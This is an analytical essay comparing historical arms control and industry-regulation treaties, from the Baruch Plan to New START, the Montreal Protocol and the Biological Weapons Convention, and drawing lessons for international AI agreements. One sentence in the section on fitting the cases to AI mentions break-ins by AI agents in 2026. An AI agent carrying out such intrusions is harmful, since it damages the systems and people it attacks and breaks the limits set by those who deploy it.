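Parity preceded the agreements of 1972, 1987 and 2010. But the agreements of 1922, 1963 and 1968 came when one or two countries were well ahead, and in 2026 Russia and the United States let their last nuclear treaty lapse while they were still equal. Parity was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement. The cases help to explain why a country that was ahead sometimes signed and why one that was behind sometimes refused.

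### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had at most about a dozen. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mining onwards. The authority would also search for secret projects, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would dispose of its bombs once the system was working.

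Moscow wanted the opposite order, in which the United States would destroy its bombs within three months of a ban and the controls would come later. If the American plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still have its bombs, while the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own project. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the American side of the bargain a "pinky promise".

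A hypothetical example shows how much trust the plan required. Suppose that Moscow valued a world without atomic bombs at 8, having its own bomb at 6, and facing an American monopoly without one at 0. It should then have accepted only if it thought Washington was more than 75 percent likely to complete the plan. The Soviet project was already under way, so Moscow would not have stayed behind for long if it refused. Negotiations continued until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

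The American nuclear monopoly is only one possible reason the Baruch Plan failed. Inspectors would have seen much of a very closed country, so Moscow might have refused even if the two powers had been equal. It is also unclear how far either government was ready to go. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* (1972) described the proposal as an early and serious attempt at control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that radical schemes of this kind can win broad support, but a government can support international control in general and still refuse to go first.

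### Battleships and Pacific bases

After the First World War the United States was building a fleet that would have overtaken Britain's and left Japan's far behind. In November 1921 Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, half of them unfinished. He asked Britain to scrap 19 and Japan 17. The resulting treaty set the tonnage of the American, British and Japanese battle fleets in the ratio 5:5:3.

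The United States had the shipyards to win a naval race, but its lead was doubtful because Congress didn't want to pay for the ships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave it equality with Britain and superiority over Japan without that expense.

Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage. American codebreakers were reading its diplomats' telegrams and knew the diplomats could settle for 60, so Hughes held out for that. In return, as Maurer (2018) points out in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan a substantial advantage in its own region.

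To see how much bases could matter, suppose a fleet loses a tenth of its remaining strength for every thousand miles it sails from a proper base. An American fleet of 10 that sailed the roughly 5,000 miles from Hawaii to the Philippines would arrive with a strength of 5.9, nearly equal to a Japanese fleet of 6. Although the treaty fixed unequal numbers, it may have left each country reasonably safe in its own waters.

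The arrangement lasted about fifteen years. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio from the start, and Maurer says Japan cheated on its naval commitments before it left.

Parity did not guarantee further agreements either. Britain and the United States had accepted equality in battleships, but a conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to limit cruisers. The two navies wanted different kinds of cruiser, and American shipbuilders had paid a lobbyist to work against a deal. At a conference in London in 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit cruisers. The naval balance had hardly changed since 1927, but Britain and the United States both had new governments.

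### Two treaties against the spread of the bomb

In 1963 the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, but it still agreed with the Soviet Union and Britain to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers the previous October, so the treaty looks like a simple case of shared danger.

Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds a motive for the test ban that had more to do with power. The Soviet Union feared a West German bomb, and it threatened West Berlin partly to signal this fear. The ban helped to stop West Germany from getting a bomb, because developing one is much harder without atmospheric tests. Both sides understood that Moscow would leave West Berlin alone in return. The United States reassured the West Germans by promising to keep a large force in their country.

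The United States, the leading power, also gave up little by accepting the ban. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the ban might even increase American superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground.

The negotiators failed to agree on underground tests. Instruments outside a country could detect explosions in the air, but they couldn't always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. To check a complete ban, Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Moscow offered three at most. The balance of power and the governments' fears were the same for both kinds of test, but they banned only the tests they could detect from a distance. This is good evidence that verification matters, although weapons designers on both sides also wanted to keep testing.

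The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides its members into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. The two superpowers first had to settle a dispute over sharing nuclear weapons within NATO. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, traces the treaty to the deal they worked out between 1964 and 1966. According to Cameron, the United States quietly dropped a plan for a fleet of missile ships with crews from several NATO countries. The Soviet Union stopped demanding wording that would have banned the existing practice of training allied forces to deliver American bombs. Signs that India was working towards a weapon had persuaded both to compromise.

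Scholars disagree about why so many other countries accepted an inferior status. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager stress the offer of civilian nuclear technology, which they think helped significantly to persuade Egypt and Ukraine. Cameron cites research by the political scientist Dane Swango that suggests the offer mattered less. The technology was not much of a reason to sign if a country could get it without signing, and the treaty let members work on civilian projects with countries that had not signed. Washington was also wary of giving members more help, and of cutting off important countries that refused to join, such as Brazil.

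Cameron's evidence suggests that security explains why countries without the bomb joined the NPT better than the offer of technology does. Such a country was safer if its neighbours didn't have the bomb either, and America's allies depended on American protection. That would make the NPT a weaker model for winning a lagging country's agreement by offering it technology, though such offers might still work in particular cases.

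Stafford and Trager count about 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons and only nine that have, which is an impressive record for an unequal treaty. But the NPT doesn't limit the arsenals of the two countries that did most to create it, which promised only to pursue disarmament. Cameron quotes the scholar Hedley Bull, who thought the agreements of this period served the superpowers' joint interest in preserving "the existing distribution of power". Part of the danger they shared was losing their position, so here the power and shared danger explanations predict the same result.

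### Rival histories of 1972

In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). One froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two sites for missiles that shoot down other missiles. Many strategists thought such defences were dangerous, because a country that struck first and destroyed most of its enemy's missiles might hope to stop the few that remained.

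"Parity" describes the balance only loosely. By Cameron's figures, the freeze allowed the United States 1,712 launchers on land and at sea and the Soviet Union 2,358, or 38 percent more. The United States had more bombers, which the freeze didn't cover. It also led in multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets, and expected to have about 3,200 of these warheads when the freeze ended. Each country was ahead in something, so both could tell their publics that the deal was fair.

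#### Maurer on competition

John Maurer distinguishes three purposes of arms control: to disarm, to increase stability by removing weapons that reward whoever strikes first, and to gain an advantage through limits that restrain the rival more than one's own side. He argues that the ABM Treaty succeeded because officials who wanted stability and officials who wanted an advantage could both accept it.

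His main evidence is how often Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, changed their position. They believed that American electronics and computers would eventually produce a far better missile defence than the Soviet Union could build.

1. In March 1969 Laird proposed a system with a dozen sites.
2. In August the Senate split 50–50 over money for the first stage, and the vice-president had to break the tie. Laird and Packard gave up hope of getting all twelve sites soon. They began to favour a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the two sites Congress would pay for.
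3. In April 1970 the United States proposed very low limits, and Moscow accepted the idea immediately.
4. That summer, senators seemed willing to pay for more sites, and Laird and Packard regretted the offer. In 1971 the Pentagon demanded four American sites for every Soviet one.
5. The Pentagon then proposed thousands of short-range interceptors for the United States, while the Soviet Union kept one site at Moscow. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger refused, because they knew the Soviets would accept nothing but equality.

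The Pentagon also won terms that would help the United States if it later changed its mind. Each country could test defences at agreed sites, research new types, and leave the treaty if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Supporters of stability saw the treaty as a permanent ban, while Laird and his allies saw it as a delay until American technology and politics were ready. The United States used the exit clause thirty years later.

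#### Adler on communities of experts

In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler tries to explain how the United States and the Soviet Union came to believe that limits on missile defence would make them safer. He credits an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and want the same policy. American scientists and strategists developed the theory of arms control in the 1950s and 1960s. The US government based its negotiating position on their ideas, which also spread to the Soviet Union and became part of the ABM Treaty.

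*Adler Emergence of Cooperation* (2008), a set of reader's notes on the article, describes two groups among the experts. One thought that clashing national interests cause wars, and the other put much of the blame on weapons. They could work together because both supported arms control in the short term. In the conclusions quoted in the notes, Adler credits the experts with helping to persuade Congress, preparing negotiating positions, and devising ways to verify a treaty and conditions for leaving it.

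Soviet behaviour did change. At a summit in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American argument against missile defence and insisted that defence was moral. Three years later, his government immediately accepted low limits on missile defence. Adler's theory may explain the change, because Soviet and American scientists had been meeting for a decade, which gave the American argument time to spread.

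A simpler explanation is that the United States had meanwhile begun funding a missile defence system. Cameron describes missile defence as the area of greatest Soviet concern, and a government can want limits on a weapon that its rival makes better without adopting a new theory. The American theory also condemned large, accurate land-based missiles, but Moscow kept building them, which we would not expect if it had fully adopted the theory. Maurer warns that the evidence on Soviet motives is limited and mixed, so we can't yet settle the question from the records.

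The two accounts of the American side are fairly compatible. Maurer shows that Laird followed Congress, and Adler thinks the experts helped persuade Congress. Cameron gives more weight to the public reaction against the Vietnam War and to senators' doubts about the system's cost and whether it would work. As in 1922, the country with the better technology signed partly because its legislature wouldn't pay to exploit the lead.

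Other historians emphasise the election. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter on the American negotiator Paul Nitze, says that Nixon and Kissinger cared little about the details as long as they had a deal before the 1972 campaign. That is hard to reconcile with their long argument with the Pentagon over the number of sites, though Nixon could have cared about both the details and the election.

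Historians also disagree about what the United States wanted to happen next. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* calls SALT I an imperfect agreement that spurred the arms race. Maurer (2022) argues in *Competitive arms control* that American leaders meant the talks to steer the race towards areas where the United States had an advantage. Warheads increased after 1972, but this is consistent with both accounts. A cap on training runs could similarly push AI competition towards better algorithms, and a government strong in algorithms might agree to the cap for that reason.

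### Unequal cuts in 1987

In the 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a missile that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. In 1979 NATO decided to prepare American missiles for Europe while offering talks. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that neither side should have such missiles, which meant that the Soviet Union would scrap missiles it had already built in exchange for the United States dropping its plan to deploy them.

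Moscow refused and walked out of the talks in 1983, when the American missiles began to arrive. Four years later, under Mikhail Gorbachev, it signed the INF Treaty, which banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Both countries ended up with none, but the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Missiles on ships and aircraft, where the United States was strong, remained legal.

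Supporters of a tough policy say the American missiles gave Moscow something to bargain for. This is plausible, because before 1983 the Soviet Union would have received very little in exchange. But the missiles alone produced no treaty in the two years before Gorbachev took power. Maurer mentions the view that Gorbachev made large concessions because he was politically weak and wanted the domestic benefits of an agreement. The Western public also applied pressure, and Cameron thinks the protests against nuclear weapons helped make Reagan more willing to talk.

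The treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, and withdrew.

### The end of New START

In 2010 Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020. In 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he couldn't admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine, but he promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), the two largest arsenals then had no limits for the first time in more than half a century.

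Neither the United States nor Russia had fallen behind the other. Kang puts their stockpiles at more than 5,000 warheads each, and China's at more than 600, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Putin had offered to keep the old limits for another year if the United States did the same. He also wanted the United States not to upset the balance, above all by building up its missile defences, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026). Trump called the offer a good idea but never accepted it, and insisted that a new treaty include China.

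American officials met Russian and Chinese officials separately in Geneva in February. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that arms talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

On 19 November, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, declared that nobody could win a nuclear war, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, had made a stronger statement on disarmament in 2022. The five countries have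 also held a formal dialogue since 2010, without tangible results.

China wants the United States and Russia to make substantial cuts first. If all three instead accepted a ceiling of 1,550 total warheads each, China could more than double its arsenal while the other two gave up over two-thirds of theirs, and the American lead over China would disappear. If all three cut by half, China would be left with about 300 warheads and the others with at least 2,500 each, which would make the American lead permanent.

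Leaving China out is no easier, because Secretary of State Marco Rubio says a treaty that ignored China's build-up would leave the United States less safe. Here a third state made it harder for two equals to agree, because the United States has to deter both of the others, whereas Snidal argued that additional states make relative gains matter less.

Relations between governments may matter more than how many weapons each side has. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defence institute CSBA, says that agreements came fairly easily after the Cold War because both sides had reasonably good will. That good will lasted long enough for the United States and Russia to sign the Moscow Treaty in 2002, which committed each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads, even though the United States had just abandoned the ABM Treaty. The contrast with 2026 fits Gray's claim that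 states can agree on arms control only when they need it least. SALT I and the ABM Treaty fit it less well, because the superpowers signed them while American troops were fighting in Vietnam and the Soviet Union was arming the other side.

### What the cases can and cannot show

In the ten years before SALT I, the superpowers came close to nuclear war, the Soviet Union caught up in missiles, and satellites became good enough to count launchers. Any of these changes could have made the agreement possible, or it may have needed all three. Fear was at its height in 1962 and soon produced a test ban, but a limit on launchers took until 1972. By then, Cameron says, people were less afraid of a clash between the superpowers. Fear alone was therefore not enough for the deeper agreement. The timing doesn't show whether parity or satellites mattered more, because both arrived in the late 1960s.

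Comparing two weapons under the same overall balance should help, as it did with SALT II and anti-satellite weapons. SALT I limited launchers, which satellites could count, and left out MIRVs, which satellites couldn't see inside a missile. This suggests that verification mattered, but the United States was also ahead in MIRVs. In 1970 it offered to ban them if Moscow accepted inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow had always refused. Moscow offered to ban production but allow the tests it needed to catch up. Each government may have used verification as an excuse to protect its position.

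Records of private discussions can be better evidence of motive when they show someone changing position. Between 1969 and 1971 Laird and Packard switched twice, each time after the mood in Congress changed. Satellites and the nuclear balance didn't change back and forth like that, so they can't explain the switches. This is strong evidence of why the two officials switched, but not of why Brezhnev signed.

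#### The missing failures

A list of famous treaties is a biased sample because it leaves out the talks that failed. If a historian finds that eight of ten treaties were between near-equals, she needs to know how many talks failed between near-equals and between unequal powers before she can conclude that parity helps.

| Talks in total | Success rate between near-equals | Success rate between unequal powers | Does parity help? |
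|---|---|---|---|
| 80 between near-equals, 20 between unequal powers | 8 of 80, or 10% | 2 of 20, or 10% | No |
| 40 between near-equals, 60 between unequal powers | 8 of 40, or 20% | 2 of 60, or about 3% | Apparently |

The ten treaties are the same in both rows, so to choose between the rows, the historian would have to count the failures, including treaties that governments never proposed because they expected a refusal. A country with an overwhelming lead may never open talks, so its refusal leaves little record. Coe and Vaynman partly avoid this problem by studying whole rivalries, including the years without an agreement.

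Much of the work on AI treaties draws on successes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons as the strongest precedents for enforceable limits on AI. Both show how an agreement can work once states have accepted it, but they are less useful for judging how likely rivals are to accept one. The Baruch Plan, the cruiser talks of 1927 and the talks on anti-satellite weapons are at least as relevant to that question. They failed under a nuclear monopoly, near-equality at sea and overall nuclear parity respectively, so they don't show that one balance of power is better for agreement either.

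### How well the cases fit AI

Of all these cases, the Baruch Plan comes closest to proposals for international control of superintelligence. Governments would again disagree over who gives up what first. But the United States has no monopoly on AI, so it can't expect China to accept controls while American labs keep working. Another difference is that the atomic bomb had destroyed two cities before anyone tried to control it. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that future technologies may not do such visible harm before governments have to act. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were a far milder warning than the destruction of those cities.

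Large data centres, like battleships, are expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. A treaty could set a ratio of computing power that preserved some of the American lead, and the United States could offer China a concession elsewhere, as it did for Japan by agreeing not to fortify bases in the western Pacific. But as algorithms improve, a ratio that both sides thought fair could be out of date within a year or two.

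In 1922 and 1972, Congress could weaken the American lead by refusing to fund it. But companies pay for most American AI development, so Congress would have to pass a law to slow it down, which is harder than withholding money.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty worked because countries could detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere from abroad. They cannot detect an AI training run that way, so the closest equivalent for AI would be a limit on the size of data centres. This would leave smaller sites unrestricted, much as the treaty still allowed underground tests.

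The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a better precedent for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other countries than for restraining the two leaders in AI, the United States and China. The two could settle their differences first and then ask other countries to join, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1960s. This approach suits advanced chips better than trained models, which are easy to copy.

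For the same reason, it would be hard to imitate the INF Treaty by banning a whole class of AI systems. Such a ban would be simple, since inspectors wouldn't have to count systems and any banned one would be a violation. But in the late 1980s each side could watch the other destroy its missiles, whereas no government can prove that it has deleted every copy of a model.

The fate of New START suggests that treaties between equals are fragile. AI talks have an advantage because no third country is close to the United States and China in AI, whereas China is catching up with the United States and Russia in nuclear weapons. But the war in Ukraine helped to end nuclear inspections that were unrelated to it, and a crisis over Taiwan could also end inspections of data centres.

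Adler's history offers some hope where formal verification isn't possible. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars have drawn lessons from the nuclear era about norms, confidence-building measures and the role of expert communities. American and Chinese AI researchers have long worked together, so ideas about safety could spread quickly between them. But while many of the strategists Adler studied worked at universities or at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, the leading experts on frontier AI often work for the companies that a treaty would restrain. Officials in both countries may wonder whether these experts' advice reflects the danger or their employers' interests.

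## Treaties that regulated a powerful industry

Governments have often had to take technical advice from people whose employers a treaty would affect. In four negotiations between 1927 and 2001, American shipbuilders, chemical companies and drug companies had a lot at stake, and each time the result was roughly what most of the firms wanted. Talks that the shipbuilders opposed failed, two treaties that chemical companies came to support succeeded, and an inspection plan that drug companies disliked collapsed.

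A government may have its own reasons for doing what an industry wants. So although this looks like strong support for the industry explanation, we also have to ask what the government would have done without the firms.

### The shipbuilders' man at Geneva

In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to limit cruisers, whose numbers the Washington Naval Treaty had not limited. Three American shipbuilders paid William Shearer, a publicist for a bigger navy, to attend. He gave reporters material against the British position. The arrangement became public in 1929, when he sued the companies for fees he said they still owed him. Time reported that the Senate then told its Naval Affairs Committee to spend $10,000 investigating him.

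The president of the New York Shipbuilding Corporation testified at the hearings that his company, together with Newport News and Bethlehem, had paid Shearer about $46,750 in total (Australian Press Association's *Big Navies*). Charles Schwab, the chairman of Bethlehem Steel, called the hiring very unwise and said he had learned of it only months later (Australian Press Association's *Big Navy Propaganda*).

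It is less clear what Shearer achieved. He told the senators that no American delegate had wanted the talks to fail and that he did not claim to have broken them up, according to the Australian Press Association's *Naval Propagandist*. But six months earlier he had written to the head of Newport News that a secret British document he obtained had influenced the Senate's handling of a bill for fifteen cruisers (United Press Association's *American Shipbuilders*). Both statements are weak evidence, because he had reason to play down his influence to senators and exaggerate it to a client.

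The positions of the two navies are better evidence, and they indicate that the talks would probably have failed even without Shearer. Britain wanted about 70 cruisers, many of them small, to protect its trade routes. The United States had few overseas bases and wanted large, long-range cruisers of 10,000 tons. It proposed limiting each country's total cruiser tonnage to between 250,000 and 300,000 tons. Even at the higher figure, 70 British cruisers would have had to average less than 4,300 tons each.

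He may still have made a compromise harder. According to the newspaper report *Against Britain*, Viscount Bridgeman, the minister who led the British delegation, complained in 1929 that someone had deliberately misrepresented his statement that Britain did not dispute America's claim to parity.

In 1930 the same three countries agreed on cruisers in London, after Britain reduced its requirement to 50 cruisers. American shipbuilders still wanted naval orders, so their interests cannot explain why one conference failed and the next succeeded. However, the Senate hearings ended ten days before the conference opened, and the scandal may have kept the shipbuilders quiet, which weakens the comparison.

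The three companies competed for naval contracts, but they jointly paid Shearer because any limit, even one that treated them equally, would have reduced orders for all of them. They could also sell merchant ships. The president of New York Shipbuilding said that American shipbuilders had spent $143,000, three times what Shearer received, to promote a 1928 law that subsidised merchant shipping.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

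Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, plastic foam and aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States stopped using them in aerosols in 1978. World production fell, then began to rise again in the early 1980s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. By 1985 the United States made only about 30 percent of the world's CFCs, so an American ban alone could not have solved the problem.

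DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs. Smith (1998) divides its behaviour into two phases. Until the mid-1980s it led the industry's opposition to further controls and set up a group for that purpose. From 1986 to 1988 it lobbied for a binding international agreement, and then for deeper cuts than governments had planned. DuPont said in 1986 that it had wanted regulators to wait because any loss of ozone would be gradual, leaving time for research.

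In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. It froze production of CFCs at 1986 levels and aimed to halve their use by the end of the century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. DuPont had backed a limit before the treaty but still saw no case for ending production altogether. It came to support a complete phase-out in March 1988, after a panel of scientists assembled by NASA reported new evidence.

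Maxwell (1997) attributes the shape of the Montreal Protocol to DuPont's economic interests, the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of new American regulation. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace campaign paper, argues that the chemical companies' strategy was always to control the market for replacements once CFCs were regulated.

This argument has some merit. Substitutes cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them until a ban created a market, and in 1988 DuPont led in developing them. But its officials said that alternatives for key uses were at least five years away, and companies in Japan and elsewhere were working on the same problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont already dominated a market worth $2.7 billion a year, and a phase-out gave its rivals a chance to take some of it, so the company was taking a risk.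 Later that year it announced a plant in Texas that would start making one substitute in 1990 (Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Taking Steps to Protect Endangered Ozone*).

Competition gave DuPont a reason to want a treaty, which put the same burden on all producers. If the United States had tightened its regulations alone, American producers would have lost sales to foreign ones.

The American government would probably have sought a treaty anyway. It had banned CFC aerosols over the industry's objections, and its negotiators at first proposed to phase out nearly all CFCs, which was further than DuPont would go until 1988. The companies had more influence on how the treaty developed after it was signed. Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 agreement a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution, and argues that business played a key part in strengthening it over the following years. He includes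 the firms that used CFCs as well as those that made them, because the phase-out depended on the users finding ways to do without them.

#### Terms that enforce themselves

A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol would still benefit from a healthier ozone layer, and it could also attract the factories that members closed. The economist Scott Barrett explains in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) how the treaty dealt with these incentives to stay out. He argues that since nobody can force a country to join or stay, a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each country does better inside it than outside, given what the others do.

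The Protocol restricted members' trade in CFCs with non-members, and later their imports of goods containing CFCs. In a simplified example, a country trades with ten others, its trade with each is worth 1, and giving up CFCs would cost it 4. The country loses its trade with every non-member if it joins, and with every member if it stays out.

| Other countries that have joined | Loss from joining | Loss from staying out |
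|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 |

The country stays out if the treaty has fewer than seven members and joins if it has more, and each new member makes staying out less attractive for the rest. Barrett calls this a tipping point. Like the stag hunt, the game has two stable outcomes, and the difficulty is getting enough countries to move together. The Protocol therefore took effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it.

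The threat of trade restrictions was believable because members had little to lose by carrying it out. Keeping out foreign CFCs protected their own producers and stopped factories from moving abroad. Barrett also stresses the money that rich countries offered from 1990 to help poorer ones switch from CFCs, since trade restrictions alone might have seemed unfair and provoked retaliation.

Members of an AI treaty could withhold advanced chips from non-members in the same way, because very few companies can make them. This might persuade medium-sized countries that need foreign chips to join. It would work less well on China, because the United States already denies China its best chips. Staying out would penalize China further only if joining would restore some of that supply.

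### Why chemical companies wanted inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors make routine visits to civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. Any member can also request a challenge inspection of a place it suspects. The treaty had the support of the American companies that would have to admit the inspectors. An industry executive said in 1997 that every senator he visited acted surprised by this support (Remillard, 1997, *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*).

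The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban itself cost chemical companies nothing, since they did not sell chemical weapons, but they worried that inspectors might learn how their manufacturing processes worked. Fred Webber, the head of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, told the Senate that the industry had started with many of the same concerns as the treaty's critics. He said it had then helped write the inspection and record-keeping rules and tested them "over and over again" (Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*).

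In a trial inspection, a team visits a working plant and tries to confirm what it makes, while the staff check whether the visitors could learn any of its secrets. Governments and companies used the results to work out "managed access", which lets a plant cover equipment, lock away papers or limit inspectors to rooms the inspectors pick at random. A plant that does any of this must find another way to convince the inspectors that it is not making weapons.

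The United States had earlier demanded inspections at any time and in any place, as it did for a while in the INF talks. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief against ratification, complains that dropping this demand put the negotiations on the fast track. This suggests that the chances of reaching a treaty at all depended heavily on the terms of inspection.

Opponents drew the opposite lesson from the government-sponsored trials. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) argued that the trials had shown how companies could lose confidential information. It said as many as 8,000 companies might have to file reports, and that most of them knew little about the treaty. Supporters put the number of affected companies at about 2,000 (Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC,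 says treaty reasonable and effective*).

A leak in a practice inspection does not settle whether the final rules were safe, because it gives negotiators a reason to change the rules. Experience with actual inspections is better evidence. In September 2000, more than three years after they began, the American negotiator Donald Mahley told Congress that the inspections had shown confidential information could be adequately protected. *Allergic Reaction*, a 2001 article by Rosenberg, quotes this testimony and describes Mahley as an opponent of a similar scheme for biology, so he had little reason to exaggerate how well inspections worked.

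The companies also wanted to keep their foreign customers. The treaty restricts members' trade in certain chemicals with non-members, as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs. Webber warned that his industry could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales if the United States stayed out (Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*). Governments had written terms that gave American companies a reason to lobby the Senate. Competition did not turn the companies against the treaty, because foreign rivals in member countries had to accept the same inspections.

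Exports may not fully explain the industry's support. The Chemical Manufacturers Association had supported a treaty for more than a decade, since before anyone knew its final trade terms. *The Relationship Between Scientists, Industry and US Chemical and Biological Weapons Policy* (2007), an unpublished conference paper, concludes that companies occasionally pursue more enlightened aims than profit. Chemical companies may also have wanted to separate their name from poison gas, which is both enlightened and good for business.

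The American government negotiated mainly for security reasons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism*. In 1985 Congress had already ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons, so a treaty would oblige other countries to do what the United States was doing anyway. The government would very likely have signed without the industry's support.

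Ratification was less certain. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. It needed 67, so eight changed votes would have defeated it. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, was a determined opponent, and critics said that inspections would burden business. The chemical industry's support made that argument much harder to use and, in Putnam's terms, enlarged the American win-set. According to the 2007 paper, the industry made a tremendous contribution to the treaty's success. But military leaders also supported ratification, and President Clinton made promises to win over Republican senators, so nobody can say which of these secured the deciding votes.

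### Germs, drug companies and government secrets

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. The United States had renounced such weapons in 1969. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Biotechnology companies barely existed at the time, so their lobbying cannot explain the lack of inspections.

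The Soviet Union went on to build an enormous secret programme. In 1979 anthrax broke out near one of its facilities in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. Borrie's *The Limits of Modest Progress* reports that South Africa cheated as well.

In 1995 members began to negotiate a protocol that would add inspections. The chairman's draft of March 2001 had three main elements:

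- Countries would declare the sites most useful to a weapons programme.
- Inspectors would visit some declared sites at random, and others to clear up questions.
- A member could ask for an investigation of any site it suspected.

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed.

#### What the companies wanted

Drug companies had objected to parts of the plan for years. GAO, the investigative office of Congress, reported in 2000 that they worried about trade secrets, the cost of inspections and damage to their reputation. Their secrets were unusually easy to steal, because a visitor who carried away a few cells of a company's bacteria could grow as many more as he liked. One strain "can represent a large proportion of a company's investment", according to a bill in Congress quoted in *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article by a university scientist and a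 drug-industry official.

In 1994 Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under a separate arrangement with the United States and Britain. The State Department handled the visit badly, which made companies more wary of foreign inspectors.

Even so, companies told the government that they could accept extensive declarations and challenge inspections, Seachrist reported, but that random or routine visits would be useless for catching violators. Rosenberg says that European companies, often branches of the same multinationals, helped their governments to support the protocol. But European companies were not simply more willing than American ones. European, American and Japanese industry groups issued a joint position paper in July 2001, according to IDSA's *The BWC and Industry*.

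DuPont, which made CFCs, feared paying a cost that its competitors would escape, and a common rule removed that fear. Drug companies feared instead that competitors would learn their secrets. Opening every company to inspectors would not remove this fear and might increase it.

#### What the government wanted

Protecting trade secrets was one of several reasons the government gave for its decision. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, Mahley (2001) argued mainly that the protocol would not catch cheats. A chemical weapons programme needs a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, but almost any sizeable biological facility could be used to make weapons. He estimated that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant sites. If inspectors made 100 visits a year to 10,000 sites, each site could expect one visit a century.

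Two other reasons had little to do with drug companies. The protocol would have opened part of America's biodefence research to inspectors, and some countries were using the talks to attack Western export controls. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial parts and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb to study the threat. Officials who knew of such projects had their own reasons to keep inspectors out.

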